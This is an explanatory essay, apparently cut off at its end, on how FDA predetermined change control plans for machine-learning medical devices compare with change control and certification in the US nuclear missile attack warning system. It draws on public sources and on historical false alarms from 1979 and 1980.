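# Why medical predetermined change control plans transfer poorly to nuclear attack warning

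## What is nuclear attack warning, and why compare it with medical devices?

Nuclear attack warning means detecting missiles headed for a country, judging whether they amount to an attack, and telling the country's leaders in time for them to act. In the United States, a network of infrared satellites, radars, processing centers and military staff does this around the clock. The network is officially called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), or the strategic warning system for short.

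Many medical devices now contain a learned model, a program whose behavior comes from training on examples instead of from rules that engineers wrote. The maker can usually improve such a device by retraining the model on newer data, but the regulator approved the version that the maker had tested. To address this, the US Food and Drug Administration uses the predetermined change control plan, a document that it approves along with the device and that lists future changes and how the maker will test and release each one. Military planners who want learned models in attack warning would face the same difficulty, since they too certify a system before they rely on it, so they might ask whether they could use similar plans.

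### One launch, from plume to president

Much of what the public knows about how the system works comes from SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of US nuclear forces. The command released a redacted copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), goes through the instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Hayes acknowledges that newer procedures and equipment may have replaced parts of it, but thinks the basic design still holds. Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from the background, discrimination means working out which detected events threaten the United States or its interests, and notification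 means sending the result to the command centers.

When an intercontinental missile leaves a silo in Asia, its engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites in high orbit can detect the hot exhaust. These satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), would probably give the first indication of any missile attack, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command by a former Pentagon space adviser (Hays and Hayes are different people). Ground relay stations pass the satellite data to a Mission Control Station at Buckley, Colorado, where computers and crews turn it into an event report.

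This detection role is hard because of background events. Aurora, solar glare, radio interference or an already known satellite can resemble a launch closely enough to produce a report, and real launches are common. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, and in recent wars combatants have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

For discrimination, staff and software use the missile's location and direction of flight to decide what it could hit. Strategic Command defines a missile threat as anything that could endanger North America (including the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast), Hawaii, or US forces, allies or national security interests. A scheduled test from an American range goes into a separate category.

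The missile in this example is heading over the Arctic, so the report matters to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both governments of attack from air or space. NORAD's staff correlate reports from different sensors, and its commander assesses whether North America is under attack. By then the missile should be climbing into the view of early warning radars in Alaska, Greenland, England and elsewhere. Radar measures reflected radio waves rather than heat, so a glint of sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite is unlikely to cause one on radar too. Dual phenomenology is the military's term for confirming an attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles.

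Sources differ on how strict dual phenomenology is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That cannot be true of the first report, because SI 534-16 allows a sensor crew to notify command centers of its own sensor's detections. Hays thinks that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Dual phenomenology is better understood as a condition for trusting an assessment than as a requirement that radar confirm a detection before anyone reports it. Nor do both kinds of sensor cover the whole threat area. Strategic Command rates a sensor system's coverage "green" once it reaches 75 percent of that area, which can leave a quarter of it to other sensors.

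Notification goes out by computer link and voice, followed by a series of conferences on secure lines. The first is held to assess the warning data, and a later one, the missile attack conference, to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response. The President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command take part.

All of these steps must fit within the total warning time, which Hays puts at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. The government does not publish how that time is divided among the steps. In a passage on theater warning, SI 534-16 refers to ten measures of effectiveness for missile warning, but censors removed them. Hayes describes them as covering such things as the delay between a sensor's receipt of data and the report, and the time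 it takes to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor. The order of events is still clear enough. The satellite report comes during the first few minutes, while the engines burn. The radars cannot confirm it until the missile rises above their horizon, which takes several more minutes. The assessment, the conferences and the President's deliberation must fit into the time that remains.

The same satellites and control station also feed theater warning, which alerts forces and allies in a region to shorter-range missiles. Those missiles' flight times are so short that commanders have chosen "assured" warning, meaning they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Strategic warning, by contrast, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Strategic Command wrote in 2011 that the ability to do each of the three roles is tied to the rate of anomalous reports.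 Operators can adjust the balance between the two, it said, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

### How much of this is machine learning?

Missile warning has long used automation. Computers filtered cluttered returns for the first missile warning radars, and Hays notes that by the 1970s the satellites' ground systems recognized infrared signatures automatically. According to Saltini and colleagues, software in the present system merges the raw feeds and raises an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path. It then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time left.

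None of this needs a model that has learned from examples. But "AI" can mean either that kind of model or software programmed with rules, which is probably why informed people appear to contradict each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that thirty specialists at a workshop in Washington in February 2025 agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing. A few months later, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. These statements are mostly compatible, because the AI that the workshop report places in early warning is "classic AI", which is programmed with rules and fuses data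 from several command centers. On machine learning, the report says only that it is likely that the United States is exploring some uses.

Shanahan's sentence is harder to reconcile with Strategic Command's announcements. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of opportunities to bring both into the nuclear systems architecture. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's modernization tasks, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Both men were describing intentions for a very large enterprise, and neither was announcing a missile detector built with machine learning.

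Research comes closer to that. According to Hays, developers are exploring AI that combines data from several sensors and helps tell real threats from space debris or solar reflections. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The agency's mission is to shoot missiles down rather than to warn the President, although some radars serve both missions.

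Saltini and colleagues go furthest, calling it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Their evidence for this is thin. They cite OpenAI's agreement to let researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories test its models, and Anthropic's classified work with the government to evaluate what its model Claude can do in the nuclear domain. Neither project has any evident connection with satellites or radars. The primer states that its authors had to infer where AI might fit because so much of the system is secret.

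According to public sources, the United States has deployed rule-based automation in strategic warning and plans to adopt machine learning somewhere in nuclear command. Using a learned model to detect attacks inside the certified warning chain is still only a subject of research and discussion, though classified programs may have gone further. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought that much of the US system was too outdated to run AI in operations soon.

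If learned models enter nuclear attack warning, they may well do so through the new satellites. The Pentagon is adding many smaller warning satellites in several orbits to the few large ones it has relied on, and Hays points out that the new ones lack the nuclear certification that SBIRS has. Someone will have to decide how much weight to give their data. Engineers now tend to use learned models to merge large numbers of readings of uneven quality.

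### What the law covers

US law addresses AI in nuclear command but covers little about warning. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". As Hays quotes it, the passage then mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action in carrying out a presidential decision, but it does not mention sensors.

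Cotton made a wider promise to the Senate, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing the President's decision, which include warning. Still, a human in the loop at NORAD can only judge what the detectors pass along, so an officer can question a false alarm but has nothing to question when a detector misses a launch.

Congress has been working on stricter rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check autonomous weapons and military AI "against adaptive adversaries" and set up a repository for data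 on failures and near misses. Those two provisions could matter a good deal for a learned warning detector if the final law applied to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bills in mid-October 2026, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's version was the committee's text.

### The terms of detection

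A medical example with invented numbers helps explain a problem that nuclear attack warning shares with medicine. Suppose a learned model reads 10,000 chest scans and raises an alarm when it finds signs of cancer. Doctors have followed all the patients and know which of them had the disease. That knowledge is the ground truth, the true answers against which the maker scores the model.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
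|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cancer | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model detects, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients that the model wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. For a detector that runs day and night, counting false alarms per year is often more useful.

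The model gives every scan a score, and the maker sets the alarm threshold, the score above which the device flags a scan. With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 96 of the 100 cancers but also flag 1,200 healthy people. Strategic Command described this trade-off for its three warning roles, and theater commanders have in effect chosen a lower threshold than the one that suits strategic warning.

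A locked model does not change in service unless people release a new version. Retraining produces a new version, which can improve both rows at once, while moving the threshold cannot. Suppose the new model catches 94 cancers instead of 90 and flags only 400 healthy patients. Both totals are better, but the new model may have found seven cancers that the old one missed and missed three that the old one found. The totals alone would not show this.

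The table can also be drawn up for missile warning, but its entries depend on which event is being detected. For launches of any kind, the top row would hold large counts. For a nuclear missile attack on North America, it holds only zeros because no such attack has happened, so sensitivity cannot be calculated.

### The problem both fields share

Approval rests on evidence about one locked version of a model, but conditions later change. A hospital buys a different scanner or begins to treat older patients. A foreign military fields a missile with a different plume, or the Space Force replaces a satellite. The people responsible for the model can leave it unchanged as it becomes less suited to current conditions, or they can retrain it and use a version that the regulator never examined. Requiring full approval for every update would ensure that the regulator examines each version, but approval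 takes so long that makers would rarely update.

Approval standards in nuclear command are, if anything, stricter. Hays describes the certification of SBIRS as a formal process to ensure that the system performs exactly as intended, without adding ambiguity or error to the chain of command, even under attack. That standard is hard to apply to a component whose makers expect to revise it. Strategic Command already has boards that control changes to the warning system, but the instruction that describes them dates from 2011, well before learned models were an option for that system.

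The medical plan is appealing because the regulator judges the method of updating in advance, together with the first version, and the maker may then release later versions that pass the agreed tests. The plan depends on those tests being informative. In attack warning, there are no recorded attacks to test on, the chance of an attack on any given day is close to zero, an enemy can study the detector and adapt to it, and ordinary service gives no feedback on the most important case, a real attack.

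Medical change control plans are only a possible model for attack warning, and no government is known to have adopted one for that purpose. The United States had hardly any framework to support such a plan. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, and the Federation of American Scientists recommended that officials write some.

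The workshop arrived at a rough test for where to use AI. Its participants thought AI was most useful where the stakes are low, the metrics are clear, real data is available and humans can oversee the results. They thought it was most dangerous where the stakes are high, ground truth is scarce and oversight is harder. They counted early warning as a low-stakes use, but they had the existing rule-based software in mind. By the same test, a learned detector of nuclear attack would be among the more dangerous uses.

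## How does a medical change control plan work?

Without a change control plan, a medical device maker must generally get new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a learned model often counts as such a change.

### From discussion paper to law

FDA proposed change control plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. The paper had no legal force. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets FDA approve a plan along with a device, and the maker then needs no further application for a change that is consistent with the plan. FDA may also require performance standards for the changes, labeling that keeps the device safe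 to use as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The section applies to devices with or without AI.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants to see for AI. It was issued in December 2024, after a draft in April 2023. Most of the guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. Plans are also optional, as officials stressed in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A maker can always submit each change separately.

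FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, apparently more for political reasons than technical ones. The FDA Group, which publishes a newsletter on the agency, reported that officials had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The December 2024 text had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and described the guidance as consistent with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The substance of the guidance seems unchanged. The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the three-part plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the earlier text.

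Makers can propose a plan through any of three routes to market. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that carry less risk. The third route, 510(k), requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Nearly all AI devices take this route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) tabulated FDA's list of such devices in September 2026 and found that 1,553 of the 1,614 entries had come through 510(k).

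### The three parts of a plan

A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends a short list of specific changes, partly to keep its review manageable.

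The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The first of its four components is data management. The maker describes how it will collect new cases and establish the correct answer for each one, which FDA calls the reference standard. If the answer comes from doctors, FDA wants to know how many there are, their qualifications, and how the maker will settle disagreements. The maker uses some cases to train the model and others to tune it, and it keeps a test set away from the developers, because a model usually does better on cases it has learned from than on new ones. Reusing the test set many times weakens this safeguard, since developers gradually learn about the cases from the results, so FDA asks how the maker will prevent this.

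In the retraining component, the maker states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. The trigger could be a set amount of new data, or evidence that incoming data have drifted from the training data.

The maker sets the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for performance evaluation in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because small losses could add up if each version had to match only the one before it. FDA also asks how the maker will ensure that improving one measure, such as sensitivity, does not make another unacceptably worse.

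The last component, the update procedures, describes how the maker will install the new version, tell users about it, revise the labeling and watch for problems afterwards. FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes and the performance they must reach. This information helps doctors, but a similar public summary for an attack warning system would also help an enemy.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It assesses each change separately by comparing the device with that change to the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

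Once FDA has approved the plan, the maker runs the tests, decides whether the results meet the acceptance criteria, and keeps the records in its quality system, the set of procedures that device makers must by law maintain. FDA does not review the results before the update is released. If the maker later files a submission for another change, it summarizes its earlier updates, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. This puts a lot of trust in the maker's quality system. For devices on the premarket approval route, FDA must refuse a plan if it finds that the maker's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules.

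### Which changes qualify?

A change belongs in a plan only if it would otherwise need a new submission and the maker intends it to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. FDA describes three types that may qualify. The maker can retrain the model on new data of the same kind to improve its measured performance. It can extend the device to new inputs, such as scans from another company's machine or the patient's age. In some cases, it can tailor the device to a group within the approved patient population once it has enough data on that group.

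By law, changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, which is its general medical purpose. FDA thinks changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. The agency would find it difficult to judge in advance whether a device with a new use would remain safe and effective. For example, a test of how well a model finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays does not show how well it would find collapsed lungs.

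FDA wants specific, testable changes because, when it approves a plan, it has to conclude that the device will be acceptable with each listed change, even though the changed models do not exist yet. Since reviewers cannot examine those models, they examine the tests that the models will have to pass. They would have no test to examine if a maker proposed only to "improve the model", but if it proposed to cut false alarms significantly while losing no more than two points of sensitivity, they could ask whether the test would stop a bad model. If FDA and the maker cannot resolve their differences over a plan, the maker may withdraw it and FDA may authorize the device without it.

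### Failed tests and deviations

If a changed model does not meet its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may run the test again only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which would presumably include a corrupted data file. The maker makes this judgment itself, at least at first, and a company eager to ship an update could be too quick to blame an unrelated cause.

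FDA calls it a deviation when the maker does not or cannot follow the plan. Examples include failures in data management or retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria. The maker can abandon a failed change without penalty, because FDA does not treat a decision to skip a listed change as a deviation. Releasing the failed change anyway would most likely require a new submission. Without one, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can take legal action such as seizing it or seeking an injunction.

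Changing the plan itself generally takes a new submission too. Otherwise a maker could lower the acceptance criteria after seeing a disappointing result.

### A hospital alarm, retrained

The FDA illustrates its guidance with hypothetical devices. One has much in common with attack warning because it is a detector that runs continuously and must balance missed events against false alarms.

The device is software for intensive care. It receives a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen readings from a bedside monitor. A learned model detects patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable, and an alarm sounds so that staff can act promptly.

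The maker's plan includes retraining the model on more data to reduce false alarms while maintaining or increasing sensitivity. FDA uses letters in the acceptance criteria where a real plan would have numbers. The false alarm rate has to fall significantly, and sensitivity, initially *y* percent, has to stay within *z* percent of the original device's.

The sensitivity requirement calls for a non-inferiority test, a statistical test to show that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the test set contains 400 episodes of instability and 20,000 hours of records from stable patients. These numbers and the results below are invented.

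| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes detected, of 400 | 360 (90%) | 356 (89%) |
| False alarms in 20,000 hours | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The retrained model gave 30 percent fewer false alarms. It also detected four fewer of the 400 episodes, because it missed 14 that the original detected and detected 10 that the original missed. This is a one-percentage-point loss of sensitivity, but another set of 400 episodes would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change, which accounts for this variation, runs from a loss of about 3.4 points to a gain of about 1.4. The model passes because even a 3.4-point loss is smaller than the five-point limit.

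Let *s*₀ be the original model's sensitivity, *s*₁ the new model's and *d* the margin. The maker bears the burden of proof and has to reject the hypothesis that *s*₁ ≤ *s*₀ − *d*. A small sample therefore counts against the maker in a non-inferiority test, whereas it would help in an ordinary test for a difference, because a real loss would be hard to detect. Suppose the retrained model detected exactly as many of 40 episodes as the original, catching one that the original missed and missing one that it caught. The interval for the difference in sensitivity would run from roughly minus seven to plus seven points, and the model would fail.

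A model that passes may still be slightly worse than the old one. Here the maker has probably accepted slightly lower sensitivity for far fewer false alarms, which may well be worthwhile in a ward where staff have started to ignore the alarm. FDA's example compares each update with the original device, so losses across successive updates cannot add up to more than the allowed margin.

FDA then describes two scenarios. In one, the maker collects data, retrains and tests as the plan prescribes, and the results meet both criteria. The maker then updates the labeling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version without a new submission.

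In the other example, the maker retrains the model to improve sensitivity, but tests show the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before. The maker notices, however, that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this claim to the device's indications for use. Adding it requires a new submission because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions. To score them, the maker would have to decide how early an alarm can come and still count as correct, which the original device did not require. Even without the new claim, the retrained model would apparently not have met the criteria above, because it did not reduce false alarms.

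FDA's other examples include these:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use of heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
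| Feeding tube checks on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example is the strictest of these. The maker had listed the change in its plan and retrained the model on new data, but it needed a new submission because it had to establish the ground truth by a different method from the one in the plan. Acceptance criteria depend on the ground truth used to score the model, so changing how the ground truth is established changes the test.

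### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorized it in 2024 with a change control plan, and its maker, IMVARIA, has since developed a second version under that plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom are affiliated with IMVARIA, compared the two versions in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

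Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two models' outputs. When those details are missing, the device uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for version 1. Among the other 217 patients, false alarms fell from 29 to 26.

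The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed comfortably. The researchers acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether version 2 is better. Ten points is a wide margin for a device that had detected 41 percent of cases, because a loss of that size would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 found.

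The study that supported version 1's authorization had used the same 300 patients. Reusing them allowed a direct comparison at low cost, but it meant the update was not tested on new patients, which the researchers list as a limitation. The results also varied considerably between groups of patients. Among those whose lung function was still good, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of cases, so the update did not improve detection of early disease, which is the hardest to see.

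### How many devices have plans?

Few makers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 through 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4 percent) had a plan. FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72 percent of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

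Other counts disagree with this one and with each other. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices in its 2024 count, including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which reviews data through April 2026, reports only 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 that the first paper reports for 2024 alone.

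The counts may differ partly because the public records are inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the reviewers had to resolve conflicts between FDA's database and the device's own summary. The reviewers also count 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, but this total appears to include devices without AI. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan, although plans are becoming more common in radiology.

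Dabek and colleagues think that "unidentified barriers" are holding makers back. One may be that makers cannot easily predict which changes they will want in a few years. If they guess wrong, the plan saves them nothing, because they will have to file a new submission anyway.

Makers may also propose plans for continuous learning, in which software retrains and updates the model without human involvement. FDA says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers limit how far the automatic updates can go. At the webinar, FDA officials encouraged makers to discuss these proposals with the agency before submitting them. It is unclear whether FDA has authorized any device that works this way. Fibresolve does not use continuous learning, as both of its versions are locked models.

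### Four conditions that the plan relies on

FDA does not set these conditions out as a list, but its approach would not work well without them.

Testing a changed device requires people to be able to obtain the true answers. For Fibresolve, specialists from several fields agreed on each diagnosis, using follow-up and, for 94.7 percent of patients, lung tissue from surgery. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. The answers were expensive to get, but the researchers had them before they scored either version. The answers don't have to be perfect, but FDA asks makers how uncertain they are and whether their errors tend to occur in the same cases as the device's errors, which would make the device look better than it is.

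There must also be many positive cases. Patients in intensive care often become unstable, so the maker of the hospital alarm can collect hundreds of episodes. The evidence weakens quickly when there are few, as the Fibresolve study shows. The device fell back on version 1 for patients who lacked the extra data, and only eight of them had the disease. It detected five of the eight, a sensitivity of 62.5 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 31 to 86 percent. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues rightly drew no firm conclusion from this group.

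A medical change control plan depends on the disease not deliberately evading the detector. A failing heart can't learn which patterns set off the alarm and avoid them, so a device's results on last year's patients are a reasonable guide to its results on next year's. Scanners, treatments and patient populations do change over time, and a germ can evolve so that a test no longer finds it, but a maker can respond by collecting newer cases and retraining. FDA also asks makers how they will keep intruders from tampering with their data, a danger that comes from people rather than the disease.

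Finally, failures in service must show up in time for someone to reverse them. If the retrained hospital alarm stayed silent while a patient deteriorated, staff would probably find out within hours from the patient's condition or other instruments. FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates, and it asks whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. It is hard to tell how well makers do this in practice, since the radiology reviewers found no continuous performance monitoring in the public summaries. A patient may be harmed before anyone notices the fault, but the maker can still restore the old version before the fault harms many others.

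## How are changes to warning systems approved today?

The US military already has procedures for controlling changes to the attack warning system, so a change control plan would have to replace them or fit inside them. The public knows these procedures mostly in outline because the military has not published the main instructions.

### Boards and certificates

Under the arrangement Strategic Command described in 2011, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office is in charge of standards. According to Hayes, it meets them through "strict control of the architectures and operational procedures", meaning the system's sensors, computers and links and the way crews use them. The office also argues for new warning capabilities, first within Strategic Command and then to the Joint Staff. It therefore has to promote upgrades and guard against bad ones, whereas in medicine the maker does the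 first job and FDA does most of the second.

The office works partly through boards. Operations Review Boards seem to handle procedures, and configuration control boards the system itself. In engineering generally, a configuration control board keeps the approved record of every component and software version, and it must consider how changing one component would affect the rest before anyone makes the change. Such a board is useful here because, as Hayes points out, a misconfiguration in theater warning can affect strategic warning through the equipment they share.

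Sensor data need separate approval. J65, a staff division of Strategic Command, certifies the infrared satellites' data for strategic and theater use. If a learned model processed those data on their way to NORAD, retraining it might require a new certificate. The published documents do not settle this.

| Document | Date | Subject | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command SI 534-16 | September 2011 | Missile warning and detection of nuclear explosions | A redacted copy |
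| Strategic Command SI 534-22 | March 2011 | Mission integrity, change control management and test control | Apparently only the title |
| NORAD Instruction 10-3 | September 2011 | The same | Apparently only the title |
| Strategic Command SI 534-14 | Unknown | Operations Review Boards | Number and subject |
| Strategic Command SI 534-21 | Unknown | Configuration control boards | Number and subject |
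| 21st Space Wing Instruction 10-202 | March 2017 | Scheduling of maintenance and tests | The full text |

SI 534-22 and NORAD Instruction 10-3 matter most because they probably set out who may approve a change and how the military must test it. They share a title, presumably because the system serves both commands. Their dates come from the references in the 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017), an instruction for the units that then ran the warning radars. The two commands may have revised both documents since.

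The military has also reorganized. Authority over these forces had passed to US Space Command by 2022, when Space Operations Command issued *HQ Space Delta 4*, a directive for the Space Force unit that now runs the satellites and most of the radars. It is unclear whether the functional manager's office and its boards moved too. Under the directive, the unit must follow a 2016 instruction, *Operational Acceptance Process*, so new systems evidently still need formal acceptance before crews rely on them.

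Changes are frequent enough that handling them is part of operating the system. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the squadron that operates the satellites must be able to take on new hardware and software updates. Another squadron at the same base develops "novel applications" of infrared data and uses experimental solutions to detect new missile threats. A learned model might well be used there before it is used in the main warning chain.

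### Scheduling a test

The 21st Space Wing's instruction shows how the military fitted a test of new software around a warning mission that never stops.

An outside agency that wanted to run a test in one of the main categories had to send each site a Test Objective Worksheet at least six weeks ahead. The worksheet listed the test's objectives, procedures, people and equipment. The site replied within five working days with comments, including how much the test would reduce the site's ability to do its job. The squadron commander, or an operations or maintenance officer acting for the commander, decided whether the unit would take part. A test control office held a weekly meeting to coordinate tests across the strategic warning system.

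The wing's scheduler then found a time for the test. The first priority was to keep full missile warning coverage, so a radar could not go offline if the loss of coverage would be unacceptable. The site also had to estimate its recall time, or how quickly it could return to operations if commanders needed it.

On the day of a test, the testers had to contact the site's test manager at least an hour before the start, or the site would cancel the test. The site asked the responsible command center for initial approval 30 minutes before the start and final approval five minutes before. The command center could refuse, amend the plan or put the test on hold because of real events.

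These rules determine whether and when a test may take place. They contain no acceptance criteria and don't specify who decides afterwards whether the new software is good enough. The unpublished instructions presumably cover both.

One public example comes closer to the medical plan. *Combatant Commanders Integrated Command and Control System (CCIC2S)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), covers a new release of the software that processes warning messages. An Air Force test squadron evaluated the release in March 2008 under a test plan that DOT&E had approved, and DOT&E rated the software effective and suitable for operations. DOT&E thus approved the method before the test, much as FDA approves a modification protocol. But DOT&E's approval covered the testing of one existing release, while FDA's covers models that the maker has yet to train.

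### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Much of this care over testing goes back to a false alarm on November 9, 1979. NORAD was completing a new computer system, the 427M, in its command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Staff were testing software on it with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, the Pentagon's command center and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

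NORAD launched ten fighters. The President's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without him. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and nobody could explain how it moved into the live system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, says only that test data inadvertently entered the live computers.

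A clearer underlying cause was that NORAD was developing software on the same computers it used to watch for missiles. It had asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got the money and built a $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs. The facility did the same job as the system in the mountain but had no electrical connection to it. Approvals that would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980).

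The facility was not yet open when test data got through twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980. The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases. On March 5, the computer of a new radar in California, which was not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. On March 6, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, and simulated data went out as real. (A second memo blames an operator in Colorado for giving the wrong order.)

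No forces reacted to either event. For the satellite test, NORAD had notified all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in its command center and kept everyone on a shared voice line, so they realized at once what had happened. The new precautions stopped people from believing the test data, even though it had still entered the live system.

NORAD also set up a permanent office, now called the Test Control Flight, to keep tests and live operations apart. Smith describes its work in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*. About 150 times a year, at least six of the flight's 18 members reconfigure the warning system so that others can test software safely. Smith reports no incident in any test the flight has overseen since 1980. That is a good record, although Smith was writing for the base's public affairs office.

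A medical device maker hardly needs such an office, because it can test a retrained model on stored scans without a bad result setting off an alarm in a hospital. Engineers could also run most tests of a learned warning detector offline, but they would eventually have to connect it to the real network, which would make an accident like the one in 1979 possible.

### June 1980: a failed chip

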